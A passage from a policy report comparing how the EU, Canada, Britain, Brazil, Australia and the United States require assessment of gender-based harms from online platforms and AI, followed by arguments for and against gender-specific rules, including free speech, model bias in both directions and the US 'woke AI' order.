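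Karagianni proposes that, under Article 27, organisations identify how an AI system affects women, men, non-binary and intersex people, and whether it reinforces or reduces existing inequalities. They would collect data broken down by gender, choose indicators such as health outcomes or labour market participation, and consider rights that matter especially to one group, such as reproductive rights when a hospital uses AI in obstetrics.

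For example, if a council used high-risk software to summarise care notes, the existing article would require it to consider who could be harmed if a summary left out an illness. Karagianni's version would also require it to compare summaries for women and men, as Rickman did.

Karagianni also warns that this proposal could lead organisations to copy the same paragraphs into three documents, because they would have to manage risks under one article, assess fundamental rights under another and then assess gender as well. One alternative is to use several short assessments, each on a specific question. A simpler remedy would be to add a few compulsory gender questions to the official template for Article 27. Neither change would apply to private employers unless lawmakers also widened the article.

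The paper emphasizes how rarely the act mentions gender. "Gender equality" appears in two paragraphs of the preamble and in one article, on voluntary codes of conduct. This is fair evidence of lawmakers' priorities, but not of what the act covers. Developers of high-risk systems must already look for bias that could lead to discrimination forbidden by EU law, which includes sex discrimination even if the provision doesn't mention it.

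### General-purpose models

Most of the language models and image generators described earlier are general-purpose models, for which the EU has a separate code of practice. Signing is voluntary, but the code offers companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the act. Developers of the most advanced models must always examine four systemic risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

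Gender-based violence and discrimination are not on that list. Henkemeier and Goodger point out that developers must consider discrimination and risks to fundamental rights, but decide for themselves, case by case, whether these amount to a systemic risk. Nobody outside the company reviews that decision until the EU's AI Office reads the company's report on the model. A similar arrangement let X leave Grok out of its assessments.

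The list is short partly because only harm on a very large scale counts as "systemic". A model that advises women to ask for slightly lower salaries might not seem to qualify, but if millions of people consult it about their pay, it could affect more women than any single employer. Bolzoni and Capraro's comparison also shows that models from the same year differ greatly in how they treat women and men, so a common test would be useful however the company classifies the risk.

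Henkemeier and Goodger argue more broadly that the EU treats AI mostly as a tool for abusers and neglects how a system can reproduce inequality by design. They want standards that include methods for auditing gender bias, systems whose decisions people can understand and challenge, and impact assessments for more than the narrow group of high-risk uses. They also object that the second draft of a code on labelling AI-generated content does not mention gender. That omission seems less important, because labelling a nude picture as fake does little to help the woman in it.

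They published their criticism in March 2026, before the EU agreed on its ban on nudifiers. The ban addresses one harm at the source, as they wanted, and doesn't depend on any assessment. It doesn't address gender bias in salary advice, medical summaries or hiring.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to fill in an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before using software to make or support decisions about people. Its topics include the type of decision, the data and how easily a mistake can be reversed. The answers produce a score, which places the system on one of four impact levels.

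The duty to carry out a Gender-based Analysis Plus starts at Level II and covers the software, its data and its decisions. At higher levels, the department also needs more outside review and more human involvement in decisions.

Under the scoring rules, good record-keeping and consultation can remove a department's duty to do a gender analysis, even though they don't make the system treat women and men equally. Level I, which doesn't require the analysis, ends at 25 percent of the maximum risk score. A department that earns at least 80 percent of the available points for good safeguards can reduce its risk score by 15 percent. A system with a risk score of 28 percent would normally fall under Level II, but the deduction lowers its score to 28 × 0.85 = 23.8 percent, which is Level I.

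Departments publish their completed questionnaires, which is more than most governments do. The immigration department, for example, rated a system that sorts visitor visa applications as Level II. The software can find straightforward applicants eligible, but only officers can refuse an application. This prevents automatic refusals, but women could still wait longer than men if the software classed a smaller share of them as straightforward.

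A reader could not learn from the questionnaire whether that happens. Departments state only whether they have done a gender analysis of the data and whether they have made it public. A "yes" confirms that the analysis exists without revealing its findings, so the completed forms are evidence of compliance more than of fairness. Victoria's reports have the same weakness, and Canada could fix it in the same way, by making departments publish the differences they find. No outside regulator enforces the directive, and departments do not risk a fine.

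### Britain's nine actions

British law covers many more services than Article 34 does. The Online Safety Act requires almost any service, whatever its size, to assess the risk of illegal content if it has British users and lets them share content or search the internet. This content includes stalking, harassment, controlling behaviour and intimate image abuse. Companies had to finish the first assessments by March 2025.

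Parliament also told Ofcom to write guidance on protecting women and girls, which it published in November 2025. The guidance deals with misogynistic abuse and sexual violence, pile-ons and coordinated harassment, stalking and coercive control, and image-based sexual abuse. It sets out nine actions:

1. Make senior people accountable for dealing with online gender-based harm.
2. Assess the risks to women and girls specifically.
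3. Publish information about their safety.
4. Test how people could abuse a product.
5. Set safer defaults.
6. Reduce the spread of abusive and misogynistic content.
7. Give users more control over what they see and who can contact them.
8. Make abuse easier to report.
9. Act against those responsible.

Under each action, Ofcom separates steps that companies must already take by law from "good practice", which is voluntary. For example, companies must by law give users a way to report illegal content. Letting a woman report or block many accounts at once during a pile-on is good practice, as is limiting how many replies a post can receive in a short time.

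The abusability tests and the gender-specific risk assessment come closest to a gender-impact assessment, and they go beyond what the law clearly requires. A company that skips them breaks no rule as long as it meets its general duties on illegal content.

Women's organisations and charities such as Internet Matters want the guidance to be binding. The evidence supports them, since none of the eight large services in the government's design study had a policy aimed directly at online violence against women. Most of the voluntary steps also cost money or reduce use of the product, and a company that acts alone may fear losing users to competitors.

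Ofcom can't make the whole document compulsory because its binding codes have to rest on the duties in the Online Safety Act. Those duties mostly concern illegal content and children, and much misogynistic material is legal for adults to post and read. Ofcom can move individual steps into the codes where they concern crimes, as it proposed in June 2025 for hash matching of intimate images. Parliament would have to change the law to make the rest compulsory.

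Ofcom plans to report in May 2027 on what companies have done, and has said it may ask the government to strengthen the law if they have done too little. The report will be most useful if it names companies and includes figures from before and after each change, because a list of new features would not show whether fewer women suffer abuse.

### Brazil and Australia

Brazil's Decree 12,976 imposes specific duties on platforms rather than requiring a written assessment. It sets a two-hour limit for removing intimate images and requires platforms to look for coordinated harassment. A regulator can check whether a platform met a two-hour deadline much more easily than it can judge the quality of a 100-page report.

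The duty to spot coordinated attacks is harder to apply. Ten thousand people may criticise a minister on the same evening because of an unpopular decision, and this can look like a coordinated attack. Software would have to consider what the messages contain and whether the accounts act together, and it would sometimes flag legitimate criticism and sometimes miss real attacks. The decree requires only proportionate measures, so a platform could slow a post's spread without deleting it.

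The decree builds on a June 2025 ruling by Brazil's Supreme Court that platforms can be liable for systematically failing to act against certain serious illegal content, including crimes committed against women because of their sex. Victims can therefore take platforms to court. A later president could withdraw the decree without a vote in Congress, but could not withdraw the ruling.

In November 2024, Australia's government announced a general digital duty of care, which would require online services to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Until then, the country's Online Safety Act had relied mainly on removing material after someone reported it. An independent review of the act recommended risk assessments and fines of up to A$50 million or 5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

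The announcement's categories of harm included harm to young people and to mental wellbeing, but not gender-based violence. A company could still have to prevent such violence as illegal conduct or as foreseeable harm. Experience with Article 34 suggests that naming it would help a little but would not guarantee a serious assessment. The quality of the guidance and the regulator's willingness to impose fines would probably matter more.

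### The United States

No US federal law requires private companies to assess how their products affect women. Federal agencies must still assess "high-impact" AI before using it, under instructions the White House budget office issued in April 2025, but these do not require a gender analysis.

In the same month, President Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, the American term for something close to indirect discrimination. The underlying civil rights laws remain, so a rejected applicant can still sue, as in the case against Workday. But an individual rarely knows how software treated thousands of other applicants, which an assessment or a regulator could uncover.

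### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who must act | When | Does it name women or gender? | Who checks | What can follow from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Yearly, and before launching high-impact features | Yes, gender-based violence | An auditor and the Commission | A fine of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover |
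| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some private users of high-risk AI | Before first use, from December 2027 | No | A national authority receives the results | Penalties set by each country |
| Canadian directive | Federal departments | Before the system goes into use | Yes, from Level II | The government itself, and readers of the published forms | No fine |
| Ofcom's guidance | Services under the Online Safety Act | No deadline for voluntary steps | Yes, women and girls | Ofcom, with a progress report in May 2027 | Nothing for skipping voluntary steps; fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue for breaking legal duties |
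| Brazil's Decree 12,976 | Platforms | Within two hours of a report of an intimate image; without a complaint for coordinated harassment | Yes, women | Courts, if a victim sues | Possible damages |
| Australian duty of care, as announced in 2024 | Online services | Continuously | Not in the announced categories of harm | The online safety regulator | Fines; the review recommended up to A$50 million or 5 percent of turnover |
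| US federal instructions | Federal agencies | Before using high-impact AI | No | Mostly the agencies themselves | The agency must stop using the system |

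## Arguments for and against gender-specific rules

Gender-specific rules range from duties to report figures separately for women and men to laws that protect only women. An argument against protecting only women may not apply to a reporting duty, so much of the dispute depends on which kind of rule people have in mind.

### The case for such rules

The supporters' reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

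1. Some harms from online services and AI fall mainly on women.
2. Rules that ignore gender miss those harms.
3. Preventing the harms is cheaper than repairing them.
4. Companies won't prevent them unless somebody makes them.
5. Governments should therefore require companies to look for harms to women specifically, and to reduce them.

Vijeyarasa starts with the example of BIA, a chatbot with a woman's name that the Brazilian bank Bradesco launched in 2018. In 2020 the bank counted 95,000 offensive messages to it, some about violence against women. Vijeyarasa argues that most harm to women doesn't originate with AI, but that AI "mirrors" and often magnifies existing inequality. The Gender in Digital Coalition, a global feminist alliance, makes a similar argument in APC's *Feminist guiding principles and commitments for global AI governance* (2026). It writes that "AI systems are not neutral",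 because people design, train and govern them within unequal societies, and women have too small a role in the institutions that do so.

Vijeyarasa argues that neutral rules miss these harms, drawing on earlier scholars of rape and tax law who found that laws written without reference to sex had results that were "anything but neutral". The Greek police school's height rule is a simple example.

Vijeyarasa also values gender assessments because they let governments plan for harm before it happens. Neither Vijeyarasa nor the coalition compares the cost of prevention with the cost of repair. Prevention is probably cheaper for sexual deepfakes, since nobody can delete a picture from thousands of phones. It is less clearly cheaper for biased salary advice, which a developer can correct in the next version of a model.

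Campaigners are most emphatic that companies are unwilling to act. In *Calls for Ofcom to be bolder in protecting women online*, the End Violence Against Women Coalition (EVAW) accuses technology companies of "delivering the bare minimum" on safety. *Stronger voices*, a policy brief on Ofcom's draft guidance, argues that many of the recommended steps are costly and companies have little incentive to take them voluntarily. In *Put Women at the Center of Global AI Governance*, Athreya (2026) calls for binding laws with sanctions and notes that xAI got a court to block Minnesota's ban on nudifiers.

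Companies sometimes act without a law, as Google did with its code-review tool. But Google left most of the problems it found unfixed, which partly supports the campaigners. A more accurate claim is that companies won't do enough when safety is expensive or makes people use the product less.

With that correction, the argument justifies requiring companies to find out how their products affect women. It doesn't establish what those companies must do about the results, or that men should have less protection.

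### Neutral rules and male victims

Laws against stalking, harassment and discrimination already protect everyone, so a rule about women may seem unnecessary or unfair. *MBC responds to Ofcom consultation*, from the British charity the Men and Boys Coalition, makes a moderate version of this complaint. It welcomes Ofcom's guidance on women and girls and accepts that they suffer more online harm overall. But it cites official figures that 878,000 men in England and Wales had experienced cyberstalking since the age of 16, about a third of all victims. It also cites a survey of teenagers in which 25 percent of boys in relationships, and 10 percent of girls, had had intimate images shared online.

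The charity wants Ofcom to write separate guidance for men and boys. Failing that, it wants the existing guidance to name them, and it rejects phrases such as "this all affects everyone". This is a request for more gender-specific rules, and its reasoning resembles Vijeyarasa's case against neutral drafting.

In *Submission*, an anonymous respondent to the same consultation defends real gender neutrality. The respondent argues that women may suffer more of a harm because they spend more time on a service, even if nobody targets them for being women. Abusers may also target women and men for their gender equally often. The respondent therefore wants Ofcom to compare how each harm affects women and men, instead of only showing that women suffer it.

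The respondent gives the example of domestic abuse, with figures of 30 percent for women and 22 percent for men. A regulator that cared only about the gap could close it by letting the men's figure rise to 30 percent, while one that helped only women would leave the men's figure unchanged. The respondent wants regulators to aim to reduce both figures to zero.

The demand for comparisons between the sexes is fair, since the British government's study of platform design gave no rates of abuse for men. But meeting it means requiring companies to collect figures by sex, and that requirement is a gender-aware rule. Ending abuse for everyone also requires knowing how it differs by sex. A safety campaign about financial sexual extortion has to reach boys, and one about stalking by former partners has to reach women in particular.

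Ofcom replies that making women and girls safer will make everyone safer, and that it held sessions with men's and boys' groups. This is convincing for features such as limits on messages from strangers, but less so for harms that a document about women leaves out. The definition of image-based sexual abuse in Ofcom's draft, as *Stronger voices* quotes it, covered sharing intimate images without consent and sending unwanted explicit ones but didn't mention extortion.

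The Men and Boys Coalition and the anonymous respondent think the guidance could breach the Equality Act, Britain's main discrimination law. That seems doubtful, because Parliament ordered Ofcom to write the guidance and the Act allows proportionate steps to reduce a disadvantage connected with sex. A rule that let women but not men report an abusive account would be much harder to defend. The neutrality objection is therefore a good argument against rules that deny men help with the same harm, but not against separate statistics for women and men, or extra guidance on women when men have the same basic protection.

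### Lawful speech

In its 2025 consultation document, *A safer life online for women and girls*, Ofcom wrote that misogynistic speech "is often not illegal" but at scale can normalise harmful beliefs in boys and men. This statement worries free-speech campaigners more than any other in the document.

Attenborough (2025) sets out the objection for the Free Speech Union, a British campaign group, in *UK's online regulator urges social media to censor lawful but 'misogynistic' speech*. The word "misogynistic" can describe anything from open hatred to an unfashionable opinion, and under Ofcom's reasoning the speaker need not intend any harm. Because software can't judge such cases well, platforms that fear the regulator will remove too much, even if the guidance is voluntary.

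Supporters of regulation concede that some of its key terms are broad or lack a settled definition. The Victims' Commissioner's *Misogyny the manosphere and online content* (2025) acknowledges that misogyny has no single definition, and uses "hatred, contempt or ingrained prejudice against women". Barker, a legal scholar who welcomes the guidance, describes the guidance's concept of harm as deliberately wide, covering behaviour that intimidates, controls or "otherwise negatively" affects women. A platform could treat a lot of ordinary argument as harmful under that concept.

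Ofcom's claim about beliefs also rests on weak evidence, and a government needs better proof of harm to restrict lawful opinions than to change a default setting.

Popa-Wyatt gives the best reply in another response to the consultation, arguing that abuse also restricts speech. A woman who leaves a platform because of threats has lost some of her freedom of expression, even though no official censored her. This is a good reason to act against threats, stalking and pile-ons. It is a weaker reason to act against a video arguing that wives should obey their husbands, which many women will find offensive but can still answer.

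BILETA, an association of British and Irish technology lawyers, supports the guidance but wants platforms to separate illegal threats from merely offensive speech, and to let users appeal to someone independent. It also wants companies to estimate how much legitimate speech a filter would block, including speech by women. Some filters have wrongly flagged Black women's language as harassment. Safer default settings raise few such problems. Stripping location data from uploaded photos, for example, denies stalkers information without restricting anyone's speech.

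Even the anonymous respondent, who opposes seven of Ofcom's nine actions, accepts safer defaults and more control for users. The free-speech objection is therefore strong against duties to remove or hide lawful misogyny, but weak against duties limited to illegal content or product design. Withholding advertising money falls between the two, because a video stays up but its creator has less reason to make another.

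Critics and campaigners also disagree about how companies will respond to voluntary guidance. Attenborough expects platforms to treat it as compulsory. Glitch argues in *Protecting Women and Girls' Online* that guidance doesn't go far enough and calls for a statutory code. SCL's *Ofcom issues final guidance on protecting women and girls online* (2025) reports that Ofcom has written to companies asking them to act immediately. Ofcom's 2027 report should provide some evidence about which of them is right, especially if it includes the number of lawful posts removed.

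### Paperwork and small companies

Vijeyarasa reports the criticism that Canada's gender assessments take too long for a government that wants to be agile. For companies, the worry is that assessments will produce a lot of paperwork and hurt small businesses most. If a thorough assessment costs £100,000, for example, that is 0.01 percent of yearly revenue for a company that takes in £1 billion, but 10 percent for one that takes in £1 million. The large company also has lawyers who already write such reports.

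Critics have good reason to worry about the documents, because the reports from large platforms and some Victorian public bodies have been uninformative. *Stronger voices*, which favours regulation, warns that weak guidance may create an "illusion of safety". It proposes that the regulator choose the risk measures, so that companies report comparable numbers instead of describing their intentions. This would also help small companies, which would no longer have to pay a consultant to design a method.

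Scaling duties by size reduces the burden further. According to Mondaq's *Ofcom issues final guidance on protecting women and girls online*, Ofcom expects the services with the highest risk and largest reach to do more. BILETA similarly suggests that large, risky services run full tests in which people play the abuser, while the rest use simple shared tools.

A rule that exempted every small company would exempt some of the most harmful ones, since a nudifier website with three employees can do more harm than a large recipe app. A better rule would use size to decide how much paperwork a company must produce, and risk to decide which protections it must have. The objection about regulatory burden is a reason not to require long written assessments from every company, but it hardly applies to bans, removal deadlines or safer defaults, none of which requires a report.

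### Bias in both directions

Most gender-specific proposals assume that women are at a disadvantage, which is often wrong for language models. The comparison of ten models found bias in both directions, and several recent hiring tests found a small advantage for women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* cites a larger study by Rozado, covering 22 models and 70 professions, in which nearly all the models preferred women. Bolzoni and Capraro mention another experiment in which models judged female characters in matched stories more favourably than male ones in 68 to 85 percent of cases, depending on the model.

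A duty to check only for harm to women would miss all of this and could also make things worse. Gao and colleagues found that models with a larger preference for Black applicants also tended to have a larger preference for women, and they suspect that both preferences come from how developers fine-tune the models. If so, a developer that trains a model harder to correct one disadvantage may create another that it never measures.

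Reversing the duty so that it covered only bias against men wouldn't help. Gerszberg and colleagues found that some models were up to three times as likely to hire women as men. Under the reversed duty, a regulator would find that gap but miss the lower pay that models recommended for women.

Audits should test both sexes on several tasks. New York City's Local Law 144 already requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Auditors divide each sex's selection rate by the higher of the two rates. If a tool selects 25 percent of women and 20 percent of men, the ratio for men is 20 / 25 = 0.8, which shows that men are at a disadvantage. The same calculation would detect a disadvantage for women. It wouldn't detect lower salary offers, which need a separate test. Bolzoni and Capraro add that audits should cover many companies' models and continue over time, since one company's result is weak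 evidence about another's.

Some supporters would reply that a tilt towards women is acceptable because it offsets an older tilt towards men. Vijeyarasa defends a deliberate tilt using the case of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates whether a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. A court denied Stefany González Escarramán a restraining order after VioGén found no such risk, and a former partner then murdered her. In 2020 the Spanish government compensated her family. Vijeyarasa suggests that such a system could classify immigrant women as at risk at a lower threshold, because they may find it harder to leave an unsafe home. Vijeyarasa accepts that this would cause more false alarms, which would affect the men accused.

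People can disagree with that proposal, but somebody would have to decide on it openly, give reasons and answer for the result. Nobody did that for the preferences that researchers found in hiring models. The symmetry objection is decisive against one-sided tests, but it allows deliberate, justified exceptions. It also strengthens the case for compulsory testing, since without tests nobody would know which gender a model favors.

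### Which women, and who counts as one

A single figure for women can hide large differences between them. BILETA criticises Ofcom's draft for treating women and girls mostly as one group, although the draft mentions that some face greater risks. *Stronger voices* cites research by Glitch that found that posts about women are more toxic than average and that Black women are the subject of more toxic posts than other women. A platform could halve abuse of white women and report good progress while leaving Black women no safer. Differences between countries also matter, as Google found when it met women in India who shared a phone with their families.

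Breaking down every figure by every trait isn't practical. Suppose a platform surveys 10,000 users and divides them by two sexes, five ethnic groups and three income levels. The 30 groups would average 333 people, and a result of 50 percent in a group that size would have a margin of error of about 5 points. Adding disability would make 60 groups and raise the margin to nearly 8 points, and the smallest groups would have much larger margins. Companies can instead choose in advance the few combinations where they expect problems, and interview people from groups too small to measure reliably.

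The definition of "woman" is more bitterly disputed. Vijeyarasa calls the harm that AI does to non-binary people particularly overlooked, and the Gender in Digital Coalition includes "gender-diverse people" among those it wants to protect. Their practical argument is that abusers and software react to how a person looks or presents. A man who sends sexual threats to a transgender woman doesn't first check her sex at birth, and a rule that excluded her would fail to protect someone who suffers the same abuse, and often more because she is transgender.

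Gender-critical writers hold that sex is a biological fact which law and statistics should record separately from gender identity. *IPSO's updated guidance*, by the British group Sex Matters, objects that the press regulator's guidance has in practice led editors to describe people by how they identify rather than by their sex. On platforms, the concern is that figures on women's safety would no longer describe one sex, and that protections meant for female people would lose their purpose. In April 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled that "sex" and "woman" in the Equality Act refer to biological sex, and added that transgender people remain protected from discrimination.

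The definition of "woman" matters more for some rules than for others. If 50 of 10,000 women in a survey are transgender, counting them can't raise the women's rate of abuse by more than half a percentage point. That difference is trivial for a common harm but could distort the figure for a rare one. A company can avoid the problem by asking about sex and gender identity in two voluntary questions and publishing results for both where there are enough responses.

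Rules about conduct don't need to define "woman". The EU's ban on nudifiers, for example, protects any identifiable person, so a court need not decide whether the victim is a woman. But when a rule gives something only to women, such as a reserved share of loans, the legislature can't avoid the disagreement over who counts as one. It has to define the term, and one side or the other will think the definition unjust.

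### Political use and the order on "woke AI"

A government that can tell companies what counts as bias can also use that power against its opponents. The Open Rights Group's *Free expression online* warns that repressive regimes could treat Britain's Online Safety Act and Ofcom's guidance as a licence to punish legitimate speech. The warning is about the whole act, but such regimes could easily copy a vague duty to suppress "harmful" views about gender and use it against feminists.

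Ideas of neutrality can differ widely, as a recent US executive order shows. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" one of the most destructive ideologies. In AI, it applies that label to the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", the use of concepts such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and "transgenderism", and discrimination by race or sex.

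Vijeyarasa thinks a system that reproduces an unequal society is biased and that someone should correct it. Under Trump's order, the correction can itself count as bias. The order's best example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures. Trump has a good point here, because a request for a historical figure has a correct answer and the model got it wrong.

When an AI system writes a story about an invented engineer, no gender is the correct one. A developer could match the gender balance of the training text, match that of the current workforce, or use an even split, and each choice reflects a view of what is normal. The order doesn't specify which choice is neutral, but it lets developers build in such judgments if users can readily find out about them. A company that openly explains its choice may therefore comply. Paired tests of hiring tools also fit the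 order well, since they detect discrimination against either sex.

The order is still in force, but officials have softened it while implementing it. Vought's (2025) memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Sellers must provide documents such as a usage policy and a summary of the model's training and known risks, and agencies may ask for bias test results. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless the White House budget office extends it. According to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025), David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had described diversity programmes as the order's main target, but the memo reads more like the rules for any high-risk contract.

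In August, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that technology companies still objected to the "unbiased AI principles" in a draft contract clause. The General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, then dropped most of that language. Its final clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and calls for "reasonable efforts" to make models accurate and objective (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). But the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using one at any time. On 20 October, a Pentagon official told purchasing staff that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory and gave them contract templates they could adapt (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

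The order covers only what the government buys, and Trump writes in it that officials should hesitate to regulate private products. This makes it less intrusive than a general ban, but a company that sells the same model to everyone might change it for all its customers to keep a federal contract.

The official in charge can interpret both "unsolicited ideological content" and "misogynistic speech" broadly. The objection that rules can be used politically is strongest against rules that rely on such phrases, whichever party writes them. It is weaker against a rule that sets the test in advance, such as a requirement to publish the results of paired résumé tests. A hostile government could still choose which differences to pursue, but inventing one would be harder because outsiders could repeat the test.
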